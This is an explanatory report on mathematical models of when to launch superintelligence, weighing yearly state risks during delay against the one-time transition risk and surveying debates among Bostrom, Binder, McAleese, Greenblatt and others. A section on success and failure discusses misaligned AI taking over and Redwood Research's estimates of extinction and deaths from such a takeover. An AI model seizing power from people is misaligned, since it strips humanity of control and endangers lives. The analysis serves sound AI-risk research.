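# Models of when to build superintelligence: yearly risk while waiting against the one-time risk of the transition

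## What is traded when superintelligence is delayed?

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. A timing model is a short piece of mathematics for working out when, if ever, people should launch such a system. Launching early is dangerous because researchers may not yet know how to align the system, which means making it reliably pursue goals that are good for people. Waiting gives them time to learn, but wars, engineered diseases and ordinary deaths continue in the meantime, and an aligned superintelligence might have prevented many of them.

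Most of the catastrophes in these models are existential. *What is existential security?*, a guide to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), gives his definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy that potential, as would an irreversible collapse or dystopia.

By late 2026, laboratories and their critics were arguing over how much to slow development. Proposals ranged from measures to pace it, from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to the global ban that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares demand in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Earlier that year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) replied in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, and Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, called the case for acceleration abhorrent.

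### State risk and transition risk

The vocabulary comes from chapter 14 of Bostrom's earlier book, *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition, and it grows with the time people spend there. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another. Ord calls a step risk a transition risk in chapter 7 of *The Precipice*, and this report uses his term from here on. According to *State vs. step risk*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction, although Beckstead had touched on it in a 2013 talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*.

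An asteroid strike is the standard example of a state risk. If nobody can deflect asteroids, a large one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is an extra year in which it could hit. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, cites Ord's estimate that the chance of an asteroid causing an existential catastrophe is about one in a million per century. People also create some state risks themselves. Each year that rival countries keep nuclear arsenals adds a little to the total chance that they use them.

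The danger of launching an untested superintelligent system for the first time is concentrated in and just after the launch, when any serious mistake by the designers takes effect. McAleese argues that total risk probably stops growing after that, because either the catastrophe has happened or the system is aligned and powerful enough to prevent later ones. How long the transition takes matters much less than how well people prepare for it. Bostrom's 2014 book compares the transition to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

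Bostrom concedes in the 2026 paper that superintelligence may arrive through a long series of advances and deployments across the economy rather than a single launch. He still models a single launch because it makes the structure of the problem easier to see, and he expects the reasoning to carry over to the gradual case. That seems fair if most of the danger falls within a short period. If the transition takes years, however, risk accumulates throughout, and state risk becomes harder to distinguish from transition risk.

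McAleese points out that delay could also leave people to develop synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology without an aligned superintelligence to help them. Either might bring its own transition risk, but the simplest timing models spread such dangers evenly over the years of waiting. The EA Forum entry infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, on the grounds that most of it is man-made. This inference is weak because some man-made risks, such as nuclear war, accumulate year by year.

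In an interview with Ord about *The Precipice*, Andy Fitch described state risks as risks to address as fast as possible and transition risks as risks to manage sustainably. Both approaches apply to superintelligence, because a successful launch might be the quickest way to end a group of state risks, but hurrying toward it makes the launch more dangerous.

### How a hazard rate accumulates

The usual measure of a state risk is its hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Call the yearly rate d and suppose that it stays constant. To find the chance of getting through T years, cut the period into n short intervals. The chance of surviving each interval is about 1 − dT/n, and the chance of surviving all of them is that number multiplied by itself n times. As the intervals get shorter, the product approaches exp(−dT), where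 exp is the exponential function. The probability of catastrophe within T years is therefore

1 − exp(−dT).

At 1 percent a year, d is 0.01, and the formula gives a total risk of about 9.5 percent over ten years and 26 percent over thirty. Adding up the yearly risks would give 10 and 30 percent, which is too high because it counts the full risk for every year, even though a civilisation may already have fallen in an earlier one.

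The range of possible rates is very wide. Ord estimates the total natural existential risk, including supervolcanoes and exploding stars, at about one in 10,000 per century, or roughly 0.0001 percent a year. The other two rates in the table are round numbers for comparison.

| Yearly hazard rate | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 30 years | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (Ord's figure for natural risks) | 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.01% |
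| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 26% | 63% |

If the yearly risk d stays constant, however small it is, catastrophe becomes almost certain over a long enough time. The average time until catastrophe is 1/d, or a hundred years at 1 percent a year. *What is existential security?* reproduces Ord's example of a risk of 1 percent per century, under which humanity would last a hundred centuries on average, about 5 percent of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead began at 1 percent per century and each century's risk were a tenth lower than the last, humanity would have about a 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, because the risks of all future centuries would add up to only 10 percentage points.

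Few hazards are constant. *Stable and Unstable Risks*, an online essay, treats asteroid impact as roughly steady from year to year and contrasts it with other existential risks that fluctuate, often dramatically. The formula still works for changing hazards if we replace dT with the hazard summed over the period. Five years at 0.5 percent followed by five at 1.5 percent give the same 9.5 percent total risk as ten years at a steady 1 percent. But someone deciding whether to wait one more year needs the hazard for that year, and the ten-year average would be too high in the first half of the decade and too low in the second.

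### A yearly rate against a one-time probability

The yearly risk of waiting can be compared with the one-time risk of launching superintelligence only once the length of the delay is specified. If waiting carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year and launching today carries a 20 percent risk, the risk from waiting reaches 20 percent after about 22 years. At 0.1 percent a year, it takes about 223 years.

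A planner needs a slightly different comparison, because the launch still happens after a 22-year wait and carries whatever transition risk is left. The comparison is between the fall in transition risk over those years and the risk that accumulates during them.

In 2022, McAleese guessed that a superintelligence launched immediately would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about 1 percentage point. Natural hazards add about 0.0001 percentage points of existential risk each year. If they were the only other threat to humanity, a year's delay would remove about ten thousand times as much risk as it added.

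McAleese admits that both guesses are very uncertain but argues that a rough figure is enough because existential risks differ by orders of magnitude. This is right for asteroids and supervolcanoes, because waiting would still be better even if the estimate of safety progress were a thousand times too high. The argument does not help much with man-made dangers. If war and engineered pandemics together carried an existential risk near 1 percent a year, a twofold error in the rate of safety progress could change whether waiting is better.

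### The inputs of a timing model

Bostrom's picture of the whole problem is a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation the patient runs a small daily risk of a fatal attack, and the risk mounts up. The operation might kill at once, though a more skilful surgeon may become available later, and success would bring many more years in better health. Most of the inputs that a timing model needs have a counterpart in this story:

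- The interim hazard (d) is the yearly hazard during the wait from causes that a successful launch would remove. A danger that would continue unchanged after the launch gives no reason to hurry.
- The transition risk today (q) is the probability that a launch now would end in catastrophe.
- The rate of safety progress (r) is the speed at which delay lowers the transition risk.
- The post-transition hazard is the yearly hazard that remains after a successful launch. McAleese in effect sets it at zero, on the argument that an aligned superintelligence could eliminate all further risks. Bostrom, who counts individual deaths, assumes that people would go on dying at about the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today.
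- The standard of value determines whose losses count, and therefore what belongs in the interim hazard in the first place.

Evidence about AI or war cannot settle which standard of value to use. Under an impersonal standard, the value of an outcome depends on the whole future, including people who may never be born, while under a person-affecting standard it depends only on how the outcome affects people who already exist.

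The choice of standard determines how much ordinary deaths count against delay. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day. That is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population, and at this rate nearly two billion people would die over thirty years. On the impersonal standard these deaths barely affect the timing, because new generations arrive and thirty years is a tiny part of the future that a surviving civilisation could have. Only existential catastrophes weigh heavily. On the person-affecting standard the same deaths are a large part of what is lost by waiting. They make the interim hazard several thousand times Ord's figure for natural existential risk, even without counting wars, and the rate rises as the people now alive grow older.

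In his 2014 book, Bostrom leaned towards delay on the impersonal standard and towards speed on the person-affecting one. He thought an existential catastrophe within a decade very unlikely if technology stood still, so on the impersonal standard a ten-year delay would sacrifice little and might greatly improve preparation. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops only the person-affecting case, whereas most earlier work, including Binder's minimal timing model of 2021, had taken the impersonal one. In a foreword to the online version, Bostrom says that he left the impersonal analysis for future work and that the best date all things considered would also depend on other factors. The comparison with surgery is likewise limited to the person-affecting standard. A patient who dies on the operating table loses one life, but a failed launch could also prevent every later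 generation from existing, and that loss counts only on the impersonal standard.

In the base case for all the worked examples below, the transition risk is 20 percent today and falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year. It is 18 percent after one year, 16.2 percent after two, about 7 percent after ten and a little under 1 percent after thirty. The risk after T years is 0.20 × exp(−rT), where r = 0.105 is the continuous rate equivalent to losing a tenth each year. Both the 20 percent and the yearly fall are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and nobody has measured either. The base case does not specify the interim hazard, because its size depends on the standard of value as well as on the facts about war, disease and misuse.

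## When does another year of waiting lower total risk?

Damon Binder published a minimal answer, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, on the EA Forum in July 2021. It applies the impersonal standard in its simplest form. In the model, humanity either achieves its full potential or goes extinct, and the only aim is to make the good outcome as likely as possible.

Binder also assumes that people can build superintelligence whenever they choose to. But an attempt that fails harmlessly leaves people where they started, so the chance of such a failure does not affect whether the attempt is worth making.

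### The waiting rule

Let S(t) be the probability that humanity survives t years of waiting, and let q(t) be the transition risk at that point. A launch then succeeds with probability 1 − q(t), so the overall chance of a good outcome is

P(t) = S(t) × (1 − q(t)).

S(t) falls over time, while 1 − q(t) rises as long as safety research makes progress. Total risk is 1 − P(t), so the best launch date is when P(t) is largest.

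To find that date, consider what a slightly longer wait does to each factor. The interim hazard d wears away the survival probability at the rate d × S(t). Write q′(t) for the rate of change of the transition risk, which is negative while the risk is falling. The product rule of calculus then gives

P′(t) = S(t) × [−q′(t) − d × (1 − q(t))].

Since S(t) is positive, waiting helps whenever the bracket is positive, which means whenever

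−q′(t) / (1 − q(t)) > d.

The left side is the proportional increase per year in the chance that a launch succeeds. Waiting lowers total risk while this increase exceeds the interim hazard, and the best time to launch is when the two become equal.

In the base case, waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 80 to 82 percent, a proportional gain of 2.5 percent. If the interim hazard is 1 percent a year, the overall chance of a good outcome rises from 80 to about 81.2 percent, so waiting lowers total risk. If the hazard is 4 percent a year, the overall chance falls to about 78.8 percent.

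Bostrom describes the optimum as the point where the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. This is correct only if "safety" means the chance of success. In the base case, the transition risk falls by 10 percent of its value every year. That rate always exceeds a hazard of 1 percent, so anyone who compared the two would never launch.

The factor 1 − q(t) multiplies the yearly risk of waiting because a catastrophe during the wait destroys a good future only if the launch would have succeeded. When the transition risk is 50 percent, half of the futures that a war cuts short would have ended in a failed launch anyway.

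McAleese leaves out the factor 1 − q(t). He compares his 1-point yearly fall in AI risk directly with d, the yearly risk from everything else, and favours acceleration if d is larger. Because 1 − q(t) is never more than 1, waiting always helps when the fall in percentage points exceeds d, but it can also help when the fall is smaller than d. At McAleese's starting risk of 50 percent, d would have to exceed 2 percent a year, not 1 percent, before an immediate launch became the better choice.

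Binder's assumption that progress is steady and linear also makes the best date very sensitive to the yearly hazard. If the transition risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percentage point a year, the best wait under his rule is the full fifty years at a hazard of 1 percent, about seventeen years at 1.5 percent, and zero at 2 percent.

### The launch threshold and the best delay

Binder goes on to assume a constant interim hazard and a transition risk that falls exponentially, as it does in the base case. If q(t) = q0 × exp(−rt), where q0 is the risk today, then the transition risk falls at the rate r × q(t), and waiting helps while

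r × q > d × (1 − q).

Collecting the terms in q turns this into q > d/(d + r). The launch threshold is therefore

q* = d/(d + r).

The best delay is the time that the transition risk takes to fall from q0 to q*. Solving q0 × exp(−rT) = q* for T gives

T = (1/r) × ln(q0/q*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If today's risk is already at or below the threshold, the best delay is zero.

Binder's example has an interim hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a transition risk that falls by 10 percent a year. The threshold is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.105), or just under 1 percent. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could become a rational gamble for humanity. A hazard of 0.3 percent a year is enough to raise the threshold to close to 3 percent.

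The next table applies the formulas to the base case, with a risk of 20 percent today and r = 0.105. The last column gives the total risk from waiting and launching if people launch at the best date.

| Interim hazard per year | Launch threshold | Best delay | Total risk at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 3.8% |
| 0.3% | 2.8% | 19 years | 8.1% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years | 15.6% |
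| 2% | 16.0% | 2 years | 19.5% |
| above about 2.6% | above 20% | none | 20% |

For the 1 percent row, the threshold is 0.01/0.115, or 8.7 percent. Today's risk of 20 percent is 2.3 times as high. The natural logarithm of 2.3 is about 0.83, and dividing that by 0.105 gives a wait of about eight years. The cut-off is 2.6 percent because at that hazard the threshold reaches 20 percent, so today's risk is already acceptable.

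The threshold does not depend on today's transition risk. Someone who puts the risk of launching now at 40 percent should launch at the same 8.7 percent threshold as someone who puts it at 20 percent, but should expect to wait longer. In the base case, each doubling of the starting risk adds about 6.6 years to the wait.

The delay also grows slowly as the hazard shrinks, because the formula contains a logarithm. Once the hazard is well below r, making it ten times smaller adds only about 22 years. McAleese, drawing on Ord's estimates, puts the state risks from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage at about 0.003 percent a year and concludes that humanity could put off superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much of this risk. The base-case formula gives a delay of 62 years at that hazard. The two results are compatible because a thousand years would add only about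 3 percent of risk, but after 62 years the transition risk is down to about 0.03 percent and more waiting can reduce it very little.

Waiting lowers total risk the most when the yearly hazard is low. At a hazard of 0.1 percent, the best delay cuts total risk from 20 percent to under 4 percent, while at 2 percent it lowers it by only half a percentage point. People should wait if the hazard is 2 percent but not if it is 3 percent, though on these numbers waiting and not waiting lead to nearly the same total risk.

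Missing the best launch date by a few years also adds little risk. If the yearly risk while waiting is 1 percent, total risk is 15.6 percent at the best date, 16.5 percent after a four-year wait, and 16.3 percent after a twelve-year wait. But waiting twenty years brings it back to about 20 percent, no better than launching today.

Bostrom's 2026 formulas contain Binder's as a special case, although they count the life-years of people alive now. If the death rate after a successful launch is zero, his formula for the best date becomes the one above, with ordinary mortality in place of the existential hazard. If the quality of life after the launch instead grows without limit, his threshold approaches d/(d + r), with the rate at which people discount the future added to d. In both cases, life after a successful launch is worth so much that the years before the launch hardly count and only the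 chance of reaching that life matters, as Binder assumes from the start.

### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

The next table keeps the interim hazard at 1 percent and today's transition risk at 20 percent, and varies the speed of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in transition risk | Launch threshold | Best delay | Total risk at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4% | 4 years | 5.1% |
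| 20% | 4.3% | 7 years | 10.7% |
| 10% | 8.7% | 8 years | 15.6% |
| 5% | 16.3% | 4 years | 19.6% |
| 2% | 33.1% | none | 20% |

If research halves the transition risk every year, people can wait for a very safe launch and still have it within four years. After that, so little transition risk remains that halving it again would remove less risk than the 1 percent hazard of another year. If the transition risk falls by only 5 percent a year, the first years of waiting lower total risk only slightly, and the yearly gain soon drops below the hazard. If it falls by less than about 3.9 percent a year, even the first year of waiting raises total risk.

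The wait is longest at an intermediate rate of progress. With these inputs, the longest wait is about eight years, at a rate near 11 percent a year, so the base case happens to be almost exactly at the peak. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his life-expectancy model, where delays are longest when progress is fairly slow but still fast enough to be worth waiting for.

A short recommended delay is therefore a poor guide to how safe the launch will be. Two planners could both want to launch in about four years, one because research is solving the problem quickly and the other because it is making almost no progress. The first would face a total risk of about 5 percent and the second nearly 20 percent. Raising research progress from 5 to 20 percent a year would lower the second planner's total risk by about nine percentage points, whereas the four-year delay lowers it by less than half a point.

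No evidence yet shows which row of the table is closest to reality. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Gan's model spreads the danger over months of AI development instead of a single launch, but its condition for a worthwhile pause comes from Binder and Bostrom. A month's pause is worthwhile if the safety knowledge it adds, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, exceeds the hazard of standing still for that month, so a pause that produces no safety knowledge only adds risk.

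### Why a lasting hazard eventually justifies launch

Binder goes further, concluding that if the interim hazard always stays above some fixed positive level, people should eventually launch, however dangerous the launch is and however quickly safety improves.

Call that minimum level m. The chance of surviving t years is then at most exp(−mt), and so is the chance of a good outcome from a launch at time t, since nobody can launch anything after humanity has gone. A launch today succeeds with probability 1 − q0. Once exp(−mt) has fallen below 1 − q0, even a perfectly safe launch at that date would be a worse plan than launching today. The best delay can therefore never exceed

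(1/m) × ln(1/(1 − q0)).

If the transition risk is 20 percent and the minimum hazard is 1 percent a year, the longest wait that could lower total risk is about 22 years, because by then the risk from waiting alone reaches 20 percent. If a launch today had a 99 percent chance of causing catastrophe, the limit would be about 460 years. A limit exists as long as a launch has some chance of success, because a constant hazard makes catastrophe certain eventually without one.

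The result gives little practical guidance when the hazard is small. If natural risks were the only lasting hazard, at Ord's estimate of 0.0001 percent a year, the limit on waiting for a 20 percent transition risk would be more than 220,000 years. Binder's argument rules out waiting forever under a lasting hazard, but it may leave an enormous range of dates open.

It also assumes that humanity cannot keep reducing the hazard by other means. In Ord's example of a steadily falling risk, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever. If launching superintelligence carried a 50 percent risk that no research could lower, humanity should not launch, provided that surviving indefinitely without superintelligence counts as a success. Binder's objective assigns no value to that survival, because it counts only the good outcome that an aligned superintelligence brings about.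 This omission is harmless if the hazard is constant, since no civilisation would then survive for ever, but it can change whether launching is the better choice if the hazard keeps falling.

The conclusion therefore depends on whether people can reduce existential risk towards zero without superintelligence, and whether the resulting future is good enough to count.

### What counts as success and failure

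In the model, a successful launch ends all existential risk. If some risk remained afterwards, launching sooner would have less benefit, and the best delay would generally be longer.

The model also treats every failed launch as extinction, but misaligned AI might take power and leave many people alive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives a rough guess of a 25 percent chance of human extinction if misaligned AI takes over, and an expected death toll of about half the people now living. The main reason to think extinction unlikely is that keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources such an AI could eventually reach, so even a slight motive to do so might be enough. Redwood Research puts the chance of some such motive at about 85 percent. A commenter on the post put it at no more than 10 to 15 percent,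 and neither figure is based on measurement.

Distinguishing takeover from extinction could change the answer from waiting to launching at once. If all failures in the base case were takeovers, and a quarter of takeovers led to extinction, a 20 percent risk of takeover would mean a 5 percent risk of extinction. That is below the 8.7 percent threshold for a hazard of 1 percent a year, so if only extinction mattered, launching at once would give the lowest total risk.

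The transition risk should include permanent loss of control as well as extinction. Redwood Research expects an AI takeover to make the future much worse even if humanity survives it.

In the cases in between, a failed launch preserves a fraction f of the value of a success, and the transition risk in the formulas becomes (1 − f) × q. When f is a quarter, the effective risk today is 15 percent, and the best delay at a 1 percent hazard falls from eight years to about five. Binder leaves out futures worse than extinction, such as ones with vast suffering, and these would make f negative. If f were −0.5, meaning that a failed launch is half as far below extinction in value as a success is above it, the best delay would be about twelve years.

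The interim hazard needs the same treatment. Many wars and pandemics would leave survivors who could rebuild. A model that counts every AI takeover as a total loss, but counts a war only if it kills everyone, is consistent only if the war's survivors could still recover most of the future's value. If they could not, the model's estimate of the hazard is too low and its recommended wait is too long.

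Successful launches may also differ in value. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that if humanity survives, its future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been. A companion essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, therefore separates work on surviving from work on improving the future that survivors get.

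Success may achieve only a fraction of the value of the best possible future. If that fraction is the same at every launch date, it doesn't affect when to launch. For example, if every success is worth a tenth of the best possible future, the probability of success, P(t), is multiplied by a tenth at every date, so the best date doesn't change. But waiting could raise the fraction if people use the time to build fairer institutions, or lower it if a dictator uses the time to entrench a regime.

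If each year of delay raises the value of a success by a certain percentage, the best date changes as if that percentage had been subtracted from the interim hazard. An improvement of half a percent a year would reduce a 1 percent hazard to an effective 0.5 percent and lengthen the base-case delay from eight years to fourteen. A decline of half a percent a year would shorten the delay to between four and five years. Changes this small would be very hard to detect, but they move the date by about as much as a large revision of the risk of war.

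### When the rule picks the wrong date

The waiting rule compares launching now with launching slightly later. This comparison is enough to find the best launch date if the hazard is constant and progress is exponential, because the gain from another year then falls steadily and crosses the hazard only once. Waiting lowers total risk until that point and raises it afterward. Binder warns in a footnote that under other conditions the chance of a good outcome may fall at first and rise again later. Gan likewise notes that a comparison at one moment cannot rank launch dates that are far apart.

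Suppose researchers make no progress for five years, perhaps because the systems they need to study do not exist yet, and then halve the transition risk every year. With a 1 percent yearly hazard and a 20 percent transition risk today, the rule favours launching immediately, because waiting another year adds danger without improving safety. But launching now gives a total risk of 20 percent, while waiting almost nine years gives less than 10 percent.

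A temporary rise in the interim hazard can mislead in the same way. At 3 percent a year, the base-case rule favors launching immediately. But if the hazard stays at 3 percent for only five years, such as during an international crisis, and then drops to 0.1 percent, the best plan is to launch after 29 years. Total risk is then about 17 percent, compared with 20 percent for an immediate launch. To choose between these plans, people need to forecast how the hazard and safety progress will change over time, because this year's figures alone would lead them to launch now.

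## How much risk is one year of delay worth?

Some writers skip the forecasts that the waiting rule needs and just state how much existential risk people should accept to avoid one more year without superintelligence. The same number is the smallest cut in risk that would justify a year of delay. If it is 0.1 percentage points, a year of delay is justified if it lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 19.8 percent, but not if it lowers the risk only to 19.95 percent.

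The lowest estimate of how much risk a year of delay is worth comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, which counts the lives that humanity forgoes by settling space later. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. A civilisation that built computers around all of them to run simulated human minds could support about 10^38 lives per century, or 10^29 per second. With only biological humans, at ten billion per star, humanity would still forgo more than ten trillion lives for each second of delay.

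Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though the argument seems to favor speed overwhelmingly. A delay forfeits only a little of the time in which people could use those stars, whereas an existential catastrophe forfeits all of it. If the resources last a billion years, starting a year late loses a billionth of the total. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point is then worth ten million years of delay, so a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.0000001 percentage points.

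That figure assumes that people value future welfare as highly as present welfare. If they instead value welfare 0.1 percent less for each year they must wait for it, delaying the whole future by a year reduces its value by 0.1 percent, and the reduction in risk needed to justify the delay becomes a million times larger.

Bostrom's figure for a year of delay also includes only the benefits that delay postpones. By Ord's estimate, natural hazards alone add a thousand times as much risk each year as Bostrom's figure.

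### Prices from 1 percent to 0.002 percent

In *Winning the power to lose*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Grace (2025) argued that people who want faster AI and people who want caution mostly disagree about facts. Everyone benefits from a good future, so whoever gets to set the pace still loses if they are wrong about the danger. Several readers replied that the two camps also disagree about values, and some gave figures for how much risk a year of delay is worth.

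Logan Riggs argued that because about 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, a year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 percentage point. Riggs applied the person-affecting standard and gave everyone equal weight. Someone who cared mostly about their own young children, who are much less likely to die in any given year, would accept the delay for a cut of 0.1 points or perhaps even 0.02. The 1-point threshold is slightly too high even on Riggs's assumptions. With a death rate of 0.75 percent and Riggs's 10 percent estimate of catastrophe, the waiting rule requires a cut of about 0.7 points.

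In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) also argues for speed mainly because of the benefits to people already alive, expecting faster medical progress and much greater prosperity for billions. In the 2025 exchange, Barnett guessed that common sense puts the risk worth one year of delay closer to 1 percent than to 0.1 percent. Societies spend heavily on health care and very little on preventing extinction, which suggests to Barnett that they care mostly about people now living.

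Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, proposed about 0.1 percent for a year of delay. Because people care more about the deaths of the young, this figure starts from the death rate of Americans in their thirties, which is 0.25 percent a year. Halving that to allow for a preference for children gives roughly 0.1 percent. Greenblatt also answered that research aimed directly at ageing gets very little money, which shows little concern about it. Barnett replied that much ordinary medicine treats the damage of old age under other names, and Greenblatt partly agreed. Neither argument is strong evidence of what people value, because health budgets also reflect what medicine can already do.

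Another commenter, habryka, thought 0.1 percent was far too high. In habryka's view, no government would knowingly accept a 0.1 percent risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner, and society would probably endorse a risk nearer 0.01 percent.

The two were estimating different things. Greenblatt had assumed that at least the United States was already taking strong action against misalignment and accepting many years of delay to do so. Each further year then carries perhaps a 1 percent chance of an outside shock, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, after which someone might build powerful AI under worse governance. Shocks that rare would add 0.1 percentage points of existential risk a year only if each raised it by about ten points on average. Once Greenblatt explained this, habryka agreed that 0.1 percent made sense. If the only harm from delay is that people die while waiting,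 Greenblatt's figure is 0.002 percent, a fifth of habryka's.

Greenblatt also suspected that people favour whatever is already happening. They might refuse to add 0.1 points of risk to get AI a year sooner, yet also refuse to wait a year to remove 0.1 points. Someone who answers both questions that way has no single amount of risk that they treat as equal to a year of delay.

The next table shows the base case for each minimum risk reduction that would justify a year's delay. In this case, the first year of waiting removes 2 points of transition risk, and each later year removes less. The planner launches when another year would remove less risk than the minimum.

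| Price of a year, in percentage points | Whose price | Base-case wait | Transition risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Riggs | 7 years | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | Greenblatt, including outside shocks | 29 years | 0.95% |
| 0.01 | habryka, for society | 51 years | 0.095% |
| 0.002 | Greenblatt, deaths only | 66 years | 0.02% |
| 0.0000001 | Bostrom in 2003, postponed benefits only | 160 years | 0.000001% |

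The first few years of waiting are worthwhile under all of these estimates, so a planner who believed the base case could begin a pause without deciding which one is right. The choice of estimate matters sooner if safety research is slow. If a year of waiting lowered the transition risk by only 0.05 percentage points, a planner using Greenblatt's 0.1 percent would launch at once, while one using habryka's 0.01 percent would wait.

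Barnett puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within thirty years at about 4 percent and doubts that a one-year pause would noticeably lower it, because safety researchers learn from building and deploying new systems. Greenblatt thinks that a well-timed two-year pause could cut the risk of an AI takeover by around half. If it also halved Barnett's 4 percent, it would remove 2 percentage points, or 1 per year of delay, which is enough to break even by Riggs's estimate of how much risk a year of delay is worth. This supports Barnett's suspicion that the two disagree mainly about facts.

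### Which risks grow during a delay?

How much risk a year of delay is worth depends on which risks change with the launch date. McAleese lists these, taking most of the figures from Ord. He guesses that the risk from AI itself falls by 1 percentage point for each year of delay, as more researchers join the field and work on systems closer to the one that people will eventually launch. Later generations might also use genetic engineering to raise human intelligence. That would speed up AI development too, but McAleese thinks it might help safety more, since trial and error may be enough to build a superintelligence but not to align one.

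McAleese estimates that each year of waiting adds 0.003 percentage points of state risk, almost all of it from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, which contribute about 0.001 points each. The yearly gain from alignment research is about 300 times larger.

New technologies are the larger worry. Ord puts the risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made dangers and 1 in 50 for other man-made ones. McAleese combines these into a risk of about 8 percent, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI, and suggests that hurrying might lower total risk if the combined figure turned out to be higher than the AI risk. But Binder's waiting rule depends on yearly changes rather than totals. If the 8 percent is spread evenly over the century, it comes to about 0.09 percent a year, less than a tenth of the yearly reduction in AI risk that McAleese attributes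 to alignment research. Even if the whole 8 percent fell within a single decade, at about 0.9 percent a year, waiting would still remove slightly more risk than it added.

The order in which technologies arrive also matters. If superintelligence comes last, people must survive the other dangerous inventions and then the AI transition. But rushing to build superintelligence first leaves less of the time needed for alignment. McAleese therefore prefers slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development.

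Delay can also make the launch more dangerous. As computer hardware gets cheaper, more groups can afford to build superintelligence, including some too small to employ safety researchers. A war between great powers, even one that posed little direct existential risk, could end the cooperation that a careful launch requires. In a timing model, these effects reduce the rate of safety progress, r, so counting only the deaths and catastrophes of the waiting years would miss them.

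### The costs of pausing

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, accepts that restraint would delay benefits to people alive today and leave civilisation exposed to other dangers for longer. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, still thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would restrain AI development considerably as systems became powerful enough to transform the world. AI systems may eventually do most alignment research, but they will also need time to do it. The strongest case is for gaining the ability to stop, which people could use if the evidence of danger grew.

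Carlsmith has doubts about how restraint would work when real governments practise it. Inspectors can track large stocks of chips more easily than new algorithms, and better algorithms let people do more with any chips the inspectors don't control, which may limit how long a pause can last. An international body that approved new systems, instead of only forbidding them, might need member states to share secrets and could concentrate power over AI. Restraint might also provoke a political backlash or let authoritarian regimes gain ground. Progress that built up during a pause could later reach a society that had not adapted to it.

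Some of these risks come from setting up a pause and don't grow in proportion to its length, so they can't be described well as a fixed amount of risk per year. Suppose creating the international body adds 3 points of risk, because someone might use it to establish a permanent dictatorship. In the base case, a one-year pause would not be worth it, because it removes only 2 points of risk, but a two-year pause would be, because it removes 3.8.

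A delay could also become permanent. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk. Wolajacy attributes AI progress to cheaper computing and rising investment, and argues that investment depends on momentum. A pause would break that momentum and probably bring an AI winter, a long slump in funding and interest, leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress.

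This argument gives more reason to expect a long delay than a permanent one. Fields, including AI, have recovered from slumps before, and continued progress in chips would make each later attempt cheaper. For the pause to last forever, governments or public opinion would have to keep blocking AI long after the original investors had gone.

A few days earlier, hadad (2026) had based an argument on politics instead of markets in *P(doom | no AGI) > 0*, whose title means that the chance of catastrophe without artificial general intelligence is above zero. If governments stopped AI completely, hadad expects that researchers might work out within ten to twenty years how to make mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. A terrorist group or rogue state might release it within another five years. According to hadad, people have to get AI right only once, but without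 it they must survive every other danger unaided for ever, and a successful global ban might be hard to reverse. Still, hadad grants that a ban could be reasonable for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from AI above about 95 percent.

Supporters of a halt don't necessarily want it to last forever. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky writes for himself and his co-author that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They reject the idea that humanity must build them now or never, and want people to take the time to do the job properly. The dispute with wolajacy and hadad is therefore partly about how likely a pause is to become permanent.

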